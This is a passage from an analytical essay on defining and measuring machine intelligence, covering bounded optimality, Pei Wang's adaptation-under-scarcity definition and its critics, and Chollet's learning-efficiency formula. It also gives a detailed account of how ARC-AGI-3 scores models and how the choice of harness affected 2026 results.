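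Even the best program will sometimes make a bad move, and theorists disagree about how to judge that move. Simon called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad prefers to judge the deliberation and its result separately. His example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs ten cents, although it costs five. Thorstad argues that their policy for when to double-check a quick answer may be perfectly rational even though the answer is irrational. On his view, a program can make the best use of its machine and still make irrational moves.

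### Whether the models can fit any behaviour

If every mistake can result from a sensible shortcut, a resource-rational model might be able to explain anything. Russell himself remarks that, with enough assumptions, one can show that people's supposed mistakes come from a program well designed for human hardware. In the extreme case, one can take any behaviour and imagine a machine that can run only the program that produces it. That program is then bounded-optimal, because the machine can run no better one.

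The stopping problem shows how this can happen with more ordinary assumptions. If someone gives up after 7 seconds instead of 16, we can explain it by assuming a time penalty of 0.05 per second instead of 0.02. Every stopping time is the best choice under some penalty. From a single observation, we can therefore infer what the penalty would have to be if the person were making the best trade, but we can't test whether they are.

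A second observation can test the model. If time costs this person 0.05 per second and we double the reward for success, they should think for about 14 seconds. If they stop after 8, we must reject the model or change it again. The charge is therefore fair only against a researcher who adjusts the costs after every result instead of fixing them first and then predicting new behaviour.

Models of this kind sometimes fail. In one type of experiment, people watch moving dots and judge at their own pace whether more are going left or right, earning points for correct answers. Lieder and Griffiths report that Bogacz and colleagues calculated how much evidence a person should gather before answering to earn the most points per second. Holmes and Cohen compared people with this standard and found that they gather too much evidence and answer too slowly. This mismatch shows that the theory does not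 fit every possible result, although a defender could try to explain it by adding a penalty for mistakes.

Other findings are harder to explain by limited resources. In belief polarization, people shown evidence against their opinion can become more confident in it. A shortage of time or memory could explain why someone changes their mind too little, but it is less clear why it would make them more confident in their original opinion.

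Lieder and Griffiths don't claim that people are perfectly resource-rational. They call the approach a "methodological device" for turning assumptions about the mind into exact models. They also let researchers stop revising a model that still fits people badly, after a reasonable attempt to base its limits on the evidence. The charge has less force for a computer, because an engineer can look up the processor's speed and memory instead of inferring them from behaviour.

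### The optimal thermostat

A simple thermostat can detect only whether a room is cold or warm, and can only turn the heating on or off. It can run four programs: always on, always off, on when cold, and on when warm. If the goal is a comfortable room in winter, "on when cold" is bounded-optimal. Probably no existing chess program is bounded-optimal for its computer, and people aren't bounded-optimal for their brains. If intelligence were the same thing as bounded optimality, the thermostat would be more intelligent than those chess programs and than people.

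Russell and Subramanian describe bounded optimality as "a machine-dependent standard of rationality". They recommend it for studying complex environments and reasonably powerful computers, which excludes thermostats. But someone has to decide how complex the environment and how powerful the computer must be, and much of what we ordinarily mean by intelligence depends on that decision.

In the stopping problem, a program can be bounded-optimal without solving anything. On the machine with one-fifth of the original speed, the best program never starts, because the first second of computation adds no more value than the delay takes away. On the double-speed machine, a program that runs for 20 seconds solves 98% of its problems for a net value of 0.58, but it isn't optimal, because stopping at 11.5 seconds would give 0.67.

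Scoring each program by the share of the best attainable value it achieves would not remove the difficulty. The 20-second program would get 87%, but the thermostat would still get 100%. We would also need to know the value of the best program, which nobody knows for chess or anything harder.

A scale of intelligence needs the same range of environments for every system. These could be all computable environments, weighted as in Legg and Hutter's measure, or a list of tasks that people do. The thermostat's program would do badly in most of them, but it might still be the best of the four programs its circuit can run. Each system's score therefore has to be the value V it achieves, not its rank among the programs its own machine can run.

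Evaluators must also decide how to handle differences between machines. They can run every program on the same machine and rank the programs by performance, but the ranking can change with the machine, as it does for the light and heavy chess programs. Testing on machines of several sizes would give each program a curve of performance against machine size, similar to the production functions that Hanson recommended. One program would then be clearly better than another only if its curve was never lower and was higher somewhere. Alternatively, evaluators can let each system keep its own machine and score what the two achieve together. This is a goal-achievement definition in which a larger computer can make a system more intelligent and slow thinking can reduce reward.

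With either option, we can rank the systems without knowing which program is optimal. Bounded optimality is more useful as a target for designers, and Russell partly presents it that way. He describes intelligence as "the ability to act successfully", and the bounded-optimal program as the one "that we should aim for". A designer with a given computer can then separate the gain from a better program from the gain from a better machine. In the stopping problem, correcting the 20-second program's stopping time would add 0.09 to its net value. Doubling the original machine's speed adds 0.19 when the original and faster machines each run their best program.

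## Intelligence as adapting with too little knowledge and time

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as a system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", a view Pei Wang has held since 1995. By this definition, a thermostat isn't intelligent because its task never requires more than its circuit can do, though the same fact allows it to be bounded-optimal.

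A system has sufficient knowledge if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory to run that procedure. A schoolchild doing long division has both, but someone deciding whether to take a job in another city has neither, since nobody knows a perfect procedure for the choice and the offer would expire before anyone could consider every consequence. Wang notes that people live reasonably well while facing such problems, and he thinks "intelligence" refers to this ability. He uses "computation" to mean following a fixed procedure for a precisely defined task.

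### Finite, real-time and open

Wang's scarcity condition has three parts. The system has to be finite, with roughly constant speed and memory, and it has to manage these resources itself. Every physical computer is finite, but people manage the resources of most computers. Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives the example of saving a file to a full disk, where the user decides what to delete.

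The system also has to work in real time. New tasks can arrive while it is busy, and each has a deadline or at least some urgency. A conventional algorithm that needs three seconds has no answer after two seconds and does not improve its answer if given seven. A system that meets Wang's requirement might have a rough answer after two seconds and a better one after seven.

The last requirement is openness. A system may limit the form of its input, such as to English sentences, but not the content of what people tell it or ask it to do. It must handle information that contradicts its beliefs and tasks beyond its present skills. Openness makes the shortage permanent, because someone can always ask the system something harder, however much it knows.

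"Insufficient" is therefore a stronger condition than "limited". A chess computer has limited time and memory, but it can stay within those limits by accepting only chess problems. Wang says that Simon's bounded rationality allows this strategy, while his own definition rules it out. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) keeps adaptation and the open environment but requires only "limited resources". The difference is smaller than it looks, because an open environment will eventually produce tasks that exceed any limit.

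### A condition, not a divisor

Wang's definition treats scarcity as a condition a system must work under to be intelligent at all. A system therefore gains nothing by using fewer resources, whereas it could raise its score that way under a definition that divides results by resources used. A pocket calculator gets excellent results for the energy it uses, but it has no intelligence in Wang's sense because it does its thousandth sum exactly as it did its first.

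Wang uses efficiency to compare systems that already meet the condition. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) says that if two versions of his own program are otherwise equal, the one that makes better use of computing time and memory is more intelligent. For comparisons in general, he writes S(t) for a system's problem-solving score at time t, and proposes that intelligence corresponds to S′(t), the rate at which the score changes. A program that scores 90 every month has a rate of zero. One that rises from 10 to 40 in three months has a rate of 10 points a month, so it is more intelligent by this measure, although it is still much worse at the tasks.

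This rate divides improvement by elapsed time, not achievement by resources used. Wang compares it with the original form of IQ, which divided a child's mental age by their age in years. A ten-year-old who performs like a typical twelve-year-old has an IQ of 120 and has, in a sense, learned faster than average. This inference works because children start from roughly the same point, but computers don't, so a computer's high score may reflect what engineers built in and is little evidence of how fast it learns. Measuring the rate of improvement also requires a hard enough test, because a system that already gets every question right can't improve and gets a rate of zero however well it learns.

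### Wang's criteria and his case for his own definition

Wang judges definitions by Carnap's four standards. He takes similarity to ordinary usage to mean that a definition must apply to an average person, allow for intelligent animals and machines, and exclude a program that only sorts a list. Exactness requires a reasonably sharp boundary, which rules out defining intelligence by equally vague words such as "mind" or "thinking". A fruitful definition helps researchers decide what to build, and a simple one is easier to use.

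He argues that each of the main alternatives has a flaw. Requiring a machine to copy the human brain or human behaviour ties intelligence too closely to one species, as if flying had to mean flying like a bird. Defining intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems leaves open which problems count. Counting all of them makes every computer program somewhat intelligent, while counting only those that people alone can solve means that a problem stops counting as soon as a program solves it. Defining intelligence as a list of separate functions, such as planning and vision, encourages researchers to build parts that don't fit together.

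Wang's definition covers people and animals, excludes ordinary software, and needs only two ideas, adaptation and scarcity. It also led him to design the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). NARS divides its processing among many tasks at once, according to their priority. It treats every belief as open to revision and forgets things when memory runs short. If someone asks it the same question twice, it may reason differently the second time because its memory has changed.

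The strength of this case depends on the weights given to the four standards, which Wang admits are subjective. Fruitfulness is the most contestable. In *State of AI at the dawn of 2021* (Hammer and Lofthouse, 2021), two NARS developers describe a robot that used the system to find and pick up a bottle while learning to avoid obstacles. A conventional neural network handled object recognition. By then, work on NARS had been going on for more than thirty years. The programs that now hold conversations and write software came from research with other aims. Wang can reply that those researchers were pursuing a different goal, but then he can't use fruitfulness to show that his goal is better.

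### What the survey can show

In a survey about definitions of intelligence, 58.6% of the 567 respondents agreed with Wang's definition. Hammer and Lofthouse report that it attracted more agreement than any other definition in the survey, but that some respondents objected to the resource constraint and the need to adapt in real time, which distinguish it from most other definitions.

Wang himself explains why a survey can't settle the matter. A survey can show how people use a word, which is what a dictionary definition describes, but a working definition proposes how researchers should use it. The result is therefore evidence that the definition is similar to how the respondents use the word, but not that it is fruitful. It is also only weak evidence that they prefer this definition, since someone can agree with several incompatible ones. Many may have liked the word "adapt" and given little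 thought to scarcity. Showing half the respondents the definition without "insufficient knowledge and resources" would have tested this.

### The exchange of 2020

Monett, Lewis and colleagues (2020) edited a special issue of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in which other researchers commented on Wang's paper. The contributors included Sutton, who defended McCarthy's definition, and François Chollet, whose own definition is based on efficient learning.

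Shane Legg also reviewed the paper. His disagreement with Wang over resources goes back to 2007, when he and Hutter called the addition of resource limits "superfluous, or wrong". Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and that people don't consider it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. The point about time limits is weak, because any examiner has to stop eventually, but his argument about idealisation is better. He says that every theory leaves things out, but that a system with unlimited resources differs fundamentally from a limited one, and a limited system doesn't necessarily come to resemble it as its resources grow. For instance, a machine with endless memory never has to decide what to forget, so studying it won't teach anyone how to forget well. Wang thinks Legg and Hutter's definition describes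 a different problem, and he doesn't call it wrong.

Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, agrees with Wang that intelligent agents must adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. Even an hour's walk through a city could unfold in too many ways for anyone to plan every response in advance, so an agent in the physical world always lacks some knowledge. But he finds "adaptation" too loose, since sand adapts to the shape of a bucket. He would add to the definition that the agent, or someone else, can impose arbitrary constraints on how it adapts, such as washing the dishes before noon without breaking any. Wang's paper already narrows "adaptation" by requiring the changes to occur within one system's lifetime and to depend on its experience, which excludes biological evolution.

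Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, want task success to count for more. They describe two kinds of intelligent system that Wang's definition might exclude. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely lacks what it needs. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the sun, polarised light and a record of their own movements. A "Fragile Genius" does something brilliant but copes badly with scarcity, like a composer of great symphonies who can't reliably feed or clothe themselves.

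Wang had anticipated part of the first objection by saying that scarcity applies to a system's overall situation, not to every task. Crosby and Shevlin reply that an expert could have ample resources in every domain and still be intelligent. Wang's paper implies that an ability which never changes is instinct, however sophisticated. The composer is less of a problem for him, because his definition requires a system only to try to cope with unfamiliar tasks, not to succeed. His later distinction between skill and intelligence separates him further from Crosby and Shevlin, since he would treat the symphonies as skill and ask how the composer became able to write them.

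Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepts Wang's definition as one of many but not as the definition for the whole field. He prefers to describe AI broadly, as a science and a set of technologies inspired by how people sense, learn, reason and act. He also argues that Wang's definition fails the test of exactness, since readers need two and a half pages of explanation to know what "adapt" and "insufficient" mean. That criticism is fair to the one-sentence version, though the explanation does make it more exact. Wang agrees that other definitions have value, but argues that they set incompatible goals and that using one name for all of them causes confusion. Stone thinks the field benefits from the mixture. Both can be right, because Stone is describing a field of research, while Wang is describing a property of systems.

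Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, similarly objects that Wang defines intelligence but not AI. He would define AI as "computational cognition", the study of how much of cognition a computer can carry out. He also rejects Wang's contrast between intelligence and computation, because AI programs have always used heuristics and a heuristic is itself an algorithm. It exactly solves a slightly different problem whose solution is good enough for the original.

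Wang accepts that each step NARS takes follows an algorithm, but he claims that no algorithm covers a whole type of problem, because the system combines the steps differently each time. This is true if the input is only the question. If the input also includes everything the system has experienced, the program computes its next action from that input, and Rapaport can call the whole process computation. The useful part of Wang's contrast is therefore the distinction between systems whose experience changes how they handle a task and systems whose experience doesn't.

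### Three test cases

A program could plan a delivery van's route by trying every order of stops. Ten stops have about 3.6 million orders, which a computer checking a billion a second can try in a few thousandths of a second. Twenty stops have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which would take the same computer 77 years. With ten stops, the program has all the knowledge and resources it needs, so its work is computation and not intelligence. A different system might use what it learned on earlier days to find a decent twenty-stop route before the van leaves, which is what Wang means by intelligence.

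Wang's definition refers to a capacity, so it avoids the strange result that a faster computer could make a system less intelligent. If the second system got a computer fast enough to check every order of twenty stops, its present job would no longer require it to adapt, but it could still adapt if someone gave it a thousand stops. The same reply applies to Legg and Hutter's example of an unbelievably powerful machine, provided that the machine is open to tasks that exceed its power. Only a machine with enough knowledge and resources for every possible task would fall outside the definition, and nobody could build one.

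An agent that adapts constantly but achieves little is a harder case. Suppose an agent studies past prices and revises its forecast every day. If prices move at random, it will be right about half the time, however sensibly it revises. Wang (2019) counts it as adaptive because he judges an adjustment by the agent's past experience, not by what happens next. Now suppose the price rises and falls on alternate days, and a cruder agent always predicts a repeat of the day before, so it changes its forecast every day and is always wrong. Wang can fault this agent because its experience contained the pattern, and he expects a system to do the best its knowledge and resources allow.

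But the rate of improvement that Wang proposed in 2022 is zero for both agents, just as it is for the calculator. To recognise the first agent as intelligent, an examiner would have to test it where there is something to learn. Task success would then count as evidence again, which partly supports Crosby and Shevlin, though task success needn't be part of the definition.

The third case is a language model whose parameters stay fixed after training. If a user tells it that "blick" means a left turn followed by a right turn, it can use the word correctly for the rest of the conversation, but the definition does not carry over to a new one. Wang describes computation as a process that returns to the same initial state after each run, and the model does this between conversations. Within a conversation, however, its behaviour changes with experience, and it accepts almost any request that someone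 can put into words.

Whether the model meets the finite and real-time requirements depends on whether the system includes the harness, the software that manages the model's memory, tools and calls. The harness often controls what is dropped when a conversation gets too long and how long the model may work. If it also saves notes for later conversations, the model and harness together can keep what they learn. Even without lasting learning, few people would say that someone with severe amnesia lacks intelligence if they can solve an unfamiliar puzzle but forget it by the next day. By Wang's own standard that a definition should stay close to ordinary usage, adapting within a conversation should count toward intelligence, even if lasting learning counts for more.

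### Human limits and machine limits

In 2020 the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths argued that limits on time, computation and communication shape human intelligence. Life is short, so people have to learn from few examples. The brain has limited computing power, so people break problems into parts. People can't copy knowledge directly into each other's heads, so they rely on language and teaching, and each generation builds on what earlier ones passed down.

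These limits constrain machines much less. AlphaZero played about 44 million practice games of chess, roughly two hundred times as many as a person would play in sixty years at ten games a day. Its owners could also add processors or copy the trained network exactly onto another machine. If people learn from few examples because their lives are short, it may seem arbitrary to demand the same of a system that can get so much more practice.

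Wang agrees up to a point. He thinks it is pointless to test a robot on human problems if its sensors are very different from human senses, and he objects to giving computers human IQ tests because engineers can train a system for the test. But he would still judge people and machines by the same abstract standard, which is how their behaviour changes with experience when their knowledge and resources are insufficient.

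That standard is reasonable where experience is scarce for everyone. In the first weeks of an unknown disease, a machine has as few cases to learn from as a doctor does, and no one can accurately simulate more. AlphaZero could play millions of games because a computer can simulate chess perfectly, so there is less reason to penalise a machine for needing more games than a person would.

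## Learning efficiency and how the ARC-AGI tests score it

AlphaZero's 44 million practice games count against it under François Chollet's definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how much skill it gains on new tasks relative to what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Chollet objects to judging systems by skill alone because developers can make a program excellent at almost any single task by giving it enough practice data or built-in knowledge, and the program may still be useless at the next task.

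Chollet distinguishes between a system that learns and the program it produces. In AlphaZero's case, the training procedure is the "intelligent system" and the finished chess network is the "skill program". Any intelligence belongs to the training procedure, even though the network has the skill. By this definition, we can't say whether the light or the heavy chess program is more intelligent, because both are skill programs. We would have to compare whatever produced them.

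### The formula

The formula starts from the shortest program that performs a task to a required standard, θ. The length of this program is a Kolmogorov complexity, the measure Legg and Hutter use to weight environments. Chollet expresses three quantities as fractions of that length.

Priors, P, are the share of the solution that the system's initial state already supplies. Experience, E, is the share that training makes available, counting only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system. Generalization difficulty, GD, is the share still missing when we combine the initial system with the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. The system's intelligence is then

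I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

The sum covers every course of training C that brings the system up to the standard, and p(C) is the probability of that course. A learner that succeeds only half the time therefore gets about half the credit. The factor ω is the value the assessor places on the task.

Suppose the shortest good program for a new game is 1,000 bits long. One learner starts with 200 of those bits and receives 300 more in training, and 400 bits of the solution go beyond what its initial state and the training examples explain. Its ratio is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. A slower learner needs to see the same training material twice to learn it. Chollet counts the material both times, so E rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the ratio falls to 0.5. A third system starts with 900 of the 1,000 bits. At most 100 bits of the solution can go beyond what it started with, so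 its ratio can't exceed 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, however well it plays.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty, the least familiar of the three, with labelled points on a line. The point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on a third point, at −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearest one labels the third point correctly. A learner that just finds the simplest rule for past examples can therefore do well only on tasks with no generalization difficulty.

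The resource in this formula is information. Two learners that reach the same skill from the same starting knowledge and the same examples get the same score, even if one takes a second on a laptop and the other takes a year in a data centre. Chollet deliberately left out computation because he thought information was the most useful focus for AI research at the time. He lists computation, time, energy and risk as factors that others could add to the formula, and notes that using little information often saves energy and avoids risk.

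Because the formula divides by P + E, it could, like other ratios, rank a nearly useless system first. Chollet avoids this in practice by recommending comparisons only between systems that can reach the same level of skill on the same tasks. He also recommends that the systems start with similar knowledge, because he considers it impractical to measure prior knowledge fully. The system that needs less experience is then the more intelligent one.

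### From grid puzzles to games

Chollet built a test on these ideas, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that people seem to be born with. They don't use language or learned symbols such as arrows. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles, which take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

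In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched a test made of small video games. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 environments, 110 of them hidden from the public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each environment has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

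The designers wanted every environment to be new. They checked whether one program could solve two environments in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the environments were probably too similar. To rule out lucky success, they also required every level after the first to remain unbeaten after a million random moves.

### Counting moves

The foundation considered several resources, including data, time, computation and risk. It made what it calls the "opinionated decision" to represent them all by action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar environment. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares those moves with a human baseline. Ten members of the public tried each environment, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among those who completed that level.

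The foundation scores a level by dividing the baseline by the number of moves the system took and squaring the result. If the baseline is 20 moves and the system takes 40, it scores (20/40)² = 25%, rather than the 50% it would get without squaring. If it takes 200, it scores 1%. During tests of commercial models, the foundation also stops a system that has used five times the human number of moves, since finishing the level at that point would score only about 4%.

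A system can get some credit for beating the baseline, but the foundation caps the ratio at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate. (The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives a maximum of 115% per level. The printed formula squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132%.)

Later levels count for more. In an environment with five levels, they have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is

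(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 = 47%

An environment's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 here. Extra credit for speed on one level can therefore make up for slowness on another but not for an unfinished level. The final score is the average of all the environment scores.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the environments, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed every level. A typical person would score much lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public environments. The average is lower because some testers gave up before the end, and because squaring reduces a slow player's score more than the cap lets a fast player's score rise.

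The score counts only moves that change the environment, so a system that reasons for an hour or simulates thousands of plans before pressing a key has used one move. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, trying things out lowers the score only when the system does it in the environment rather than internally.

### From under 1% to nearly 100%

At launch, the leading commercial models scored close to zero. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model that matched people on only the first of five levels in every environment would have scored about 6.7%.

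OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% two weeks later. OpenAI was puzzled by its result, since the same model had proved an open mathematical conjecture and finished a Pokémon game. Its staff found that the harness, the foundation's testing software, explained much of the result. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn, with a shrinking record of what it had tried.

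OpenAI then ran the public environments with two settings that it uses in its products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but the foundation later found a similar effect in its own tests.

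The model in those tests was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on the 55 semi-private environments, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations.

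| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Standard harness: cost | Provider's adapter: score | Provider's adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

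With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games. It now reports that advanced models tend either to fail to learn how a game works or to learn it and then use about as few moves as people do.

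Newspapers and websites often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. In the standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, still an eightfold improvement in about two months.

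### Why more thinking cost less

With the adapter, each increase in reasoning effort made the whole test cheaper, although more reasoning before each move would be expected to raise the cost. Maximum effort cost 26% less than no effort. In the standard harness the trend was uneven, but maximum effort was again the cheapest setting, at about half the cost of no effort.

The likely reason is that the total cost depends on the number of moves as well as the cost of each one. At every move the model has to process the current grid and the record of the game so far. Suppose this costs 10 cents per move. A model that spends another 5 cents per move on thinking and needs 500 moves costs $75, while one that spends another 20 cents per move and needs 200 moves costs $60. Failure is expensive too, because a model that never understands a level can keep making moves until it reaches the limit of five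 times the human number.

The adapter saves money differently, by letting the model remember its earlier conclusions. The model doesn't have to reach them again, so it needs less thinking per move. On games solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. The model's parameters were the same in both, so the score and the cost depend on the harness as well as the model.

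Although Astra used few moves, its best run cost about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved, so Astra cost roughly 20 to 27 times as much per game. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the foundation also paid people who failed. The foundation also estimates that the energy a player's brain uses would cost 0.067 cents per game as electricity. That figure is less useful for comparison, because the price of a commercial model also covers hardware, staff and profit.

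Astra would rank above the typical tester under a definition that counts moves, but far below under one that divides results by money spent. The two definitions agree up to a point about Astra's own settings, because careful thinking saved both moves and money. But the scoring doesn't guarantee this agreement, because it doesn't count computation between moves.

### The results of December 2026

By the end of the year, several models had nearly perfect scores with their providers' adapters. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% in the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%, about 11 points above GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize also lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%,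 presumably with an adapter. The choice of harness therefore changes which model ranks first.

The foundation reports the number from the standard harness because the harness gives every model the same conditions, and it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under them. It also reports the number from the adapter to show what a model can do with the memory its developers designed for it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. Although the human testers had no scratch pad, nobody erased their reasoning after each move.

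Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built one that let a model search its own history by running code. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. In July, when the best official score was far lower, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed custom systems that scored 99% to 100% on the public games for between $400 and $2,986. Their builders could study those games beforehand, and the games are easier than the hidden ones. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Some of the efficiency in such results comes from people who worked out in advance how to play.

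The foundation doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It points out that the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

### Cheap solvers for the grid puzzles

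The foundation's yearly competition limits the computing power that entries may use. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best 2025 entry solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. Among systems outside the competition, ARC Prize (2025) lists one that solved 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle and another that solved 54% at $30.

Other systems were much cheaper. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small neural network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single gaming graphics card. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network. It searches for short rules that explain the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for patterns such as objects. It solved 13.33% of the public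 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035.

Case and Danger's program scores about 380,000 percentage points per dollar, the competition winner 120 and the $30 system 1.8, though the comparison is rough because the sets of puzzles differ. All three can be on the cost-performance frontier.

A low price doesn't show that a system learns efficiently in Chollet's sense. The 2025 winner, a model with four billion parameters, was trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles, which count as experience. Vakde avoided artificial puzzles and trained his network on only about a thousand puzzles, to find out how much it could learn from little data. Case and Danger's program needed hardly any training, but they supplied its pattern detectors, which count as priors. Chollet recommends building in core knowledge, so their method fits his test, but the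 formula would still include any relevant knowledge in the detectors.

Small systems have improved quickly. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner, which can run offline, solved 91.25% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%. It was tested on a different set of hidden games from the commercial models, but its score suggests that playing the games in few moves doesn't have to cost thousands of dollars.

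### Whether moves are the right thing to count

The foundation counts moves because people and machines both make them, so they can be compared directly, whereas nobody knows how to compare a second of human thought with a second of computing. It adds that a player who makes fewer moves needs less data about the environment and runs less risk of losing, and that counting moves penalises systems that blindly try everything.

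The last of these claims is only partly true. The score penalises brute-force moves in the environment but not brute-force search inside the machine. A system that learns a game's rules from a few moves and then searches every possible plan internally can get full marks. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks that intelligence includes averting an explosion of search. ARC Prize itself seems to want more than its score measures. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources", and it plots each system's score against its cost, but the cost doesn't change the score.

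Counting moves makes more sense as a measure of experience, which Chollet's formula requires, but the measure is only approximate. A single move may reveal a great deal about a game or nothing at all, and once the player understands the rules, most of the remaining moves only carry out a plan. The foundation counts these moves as well as the ones used to explore the game.

### The training that nobody counts

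A commercial model has already learned from an enormous amount of text and code before its first move in ARC-AGI-3. The score does not account for this, although Chollet's formula has a term for prior knowledge. His 2019 advice was stricter than the formula and, read literally, excludes every model on the leaderboard. He wrote that a test of this kind should assume a specific set of priors, and that AI systems with more extensive ones "should not be benchmarked using such a test".

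Chollet's definition partly answers this, because P includes only knowledge that is relevant to the task. A model's knowledge of French history, for example, does not count when it plays an unfamiliar game. The foundation therefore tries to make prior knowledge irrelevant by hiding most of the environments, making them unlike existing games, and excluding systems specially prepared for the test from its official leaderboard. The scoring also does not subtract the decades of experience that people bring to the test.

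This defence depends on the environments being unfamiliar, and the foundation doubts that its earlier tests met that condition. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, perhaps by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, but the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers.

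For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones. But developers could still train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general kind, and the score alone can't show whether they have. A jump from under 1% to over 60% in six months could come from better learning, more relevant practice, or both.

A harder question is whether Astra's playing style counts as prior knowledge. ARC Prize found that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it invented as it played. It presumably learned to do this from a great deal of code and mathematics. If the habit is knowledge, Chollet's formula should count it as a prior and lower the score. But he exempts general learning strategies because he regards them as intelligence itself. He admits that the line between knowledge and such strategies is partly subjective. Whether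 Astra is an efficient learner or a system that had already done most of its learning depends largely on where we draw that line.

### Learning efficiency as a universal definition

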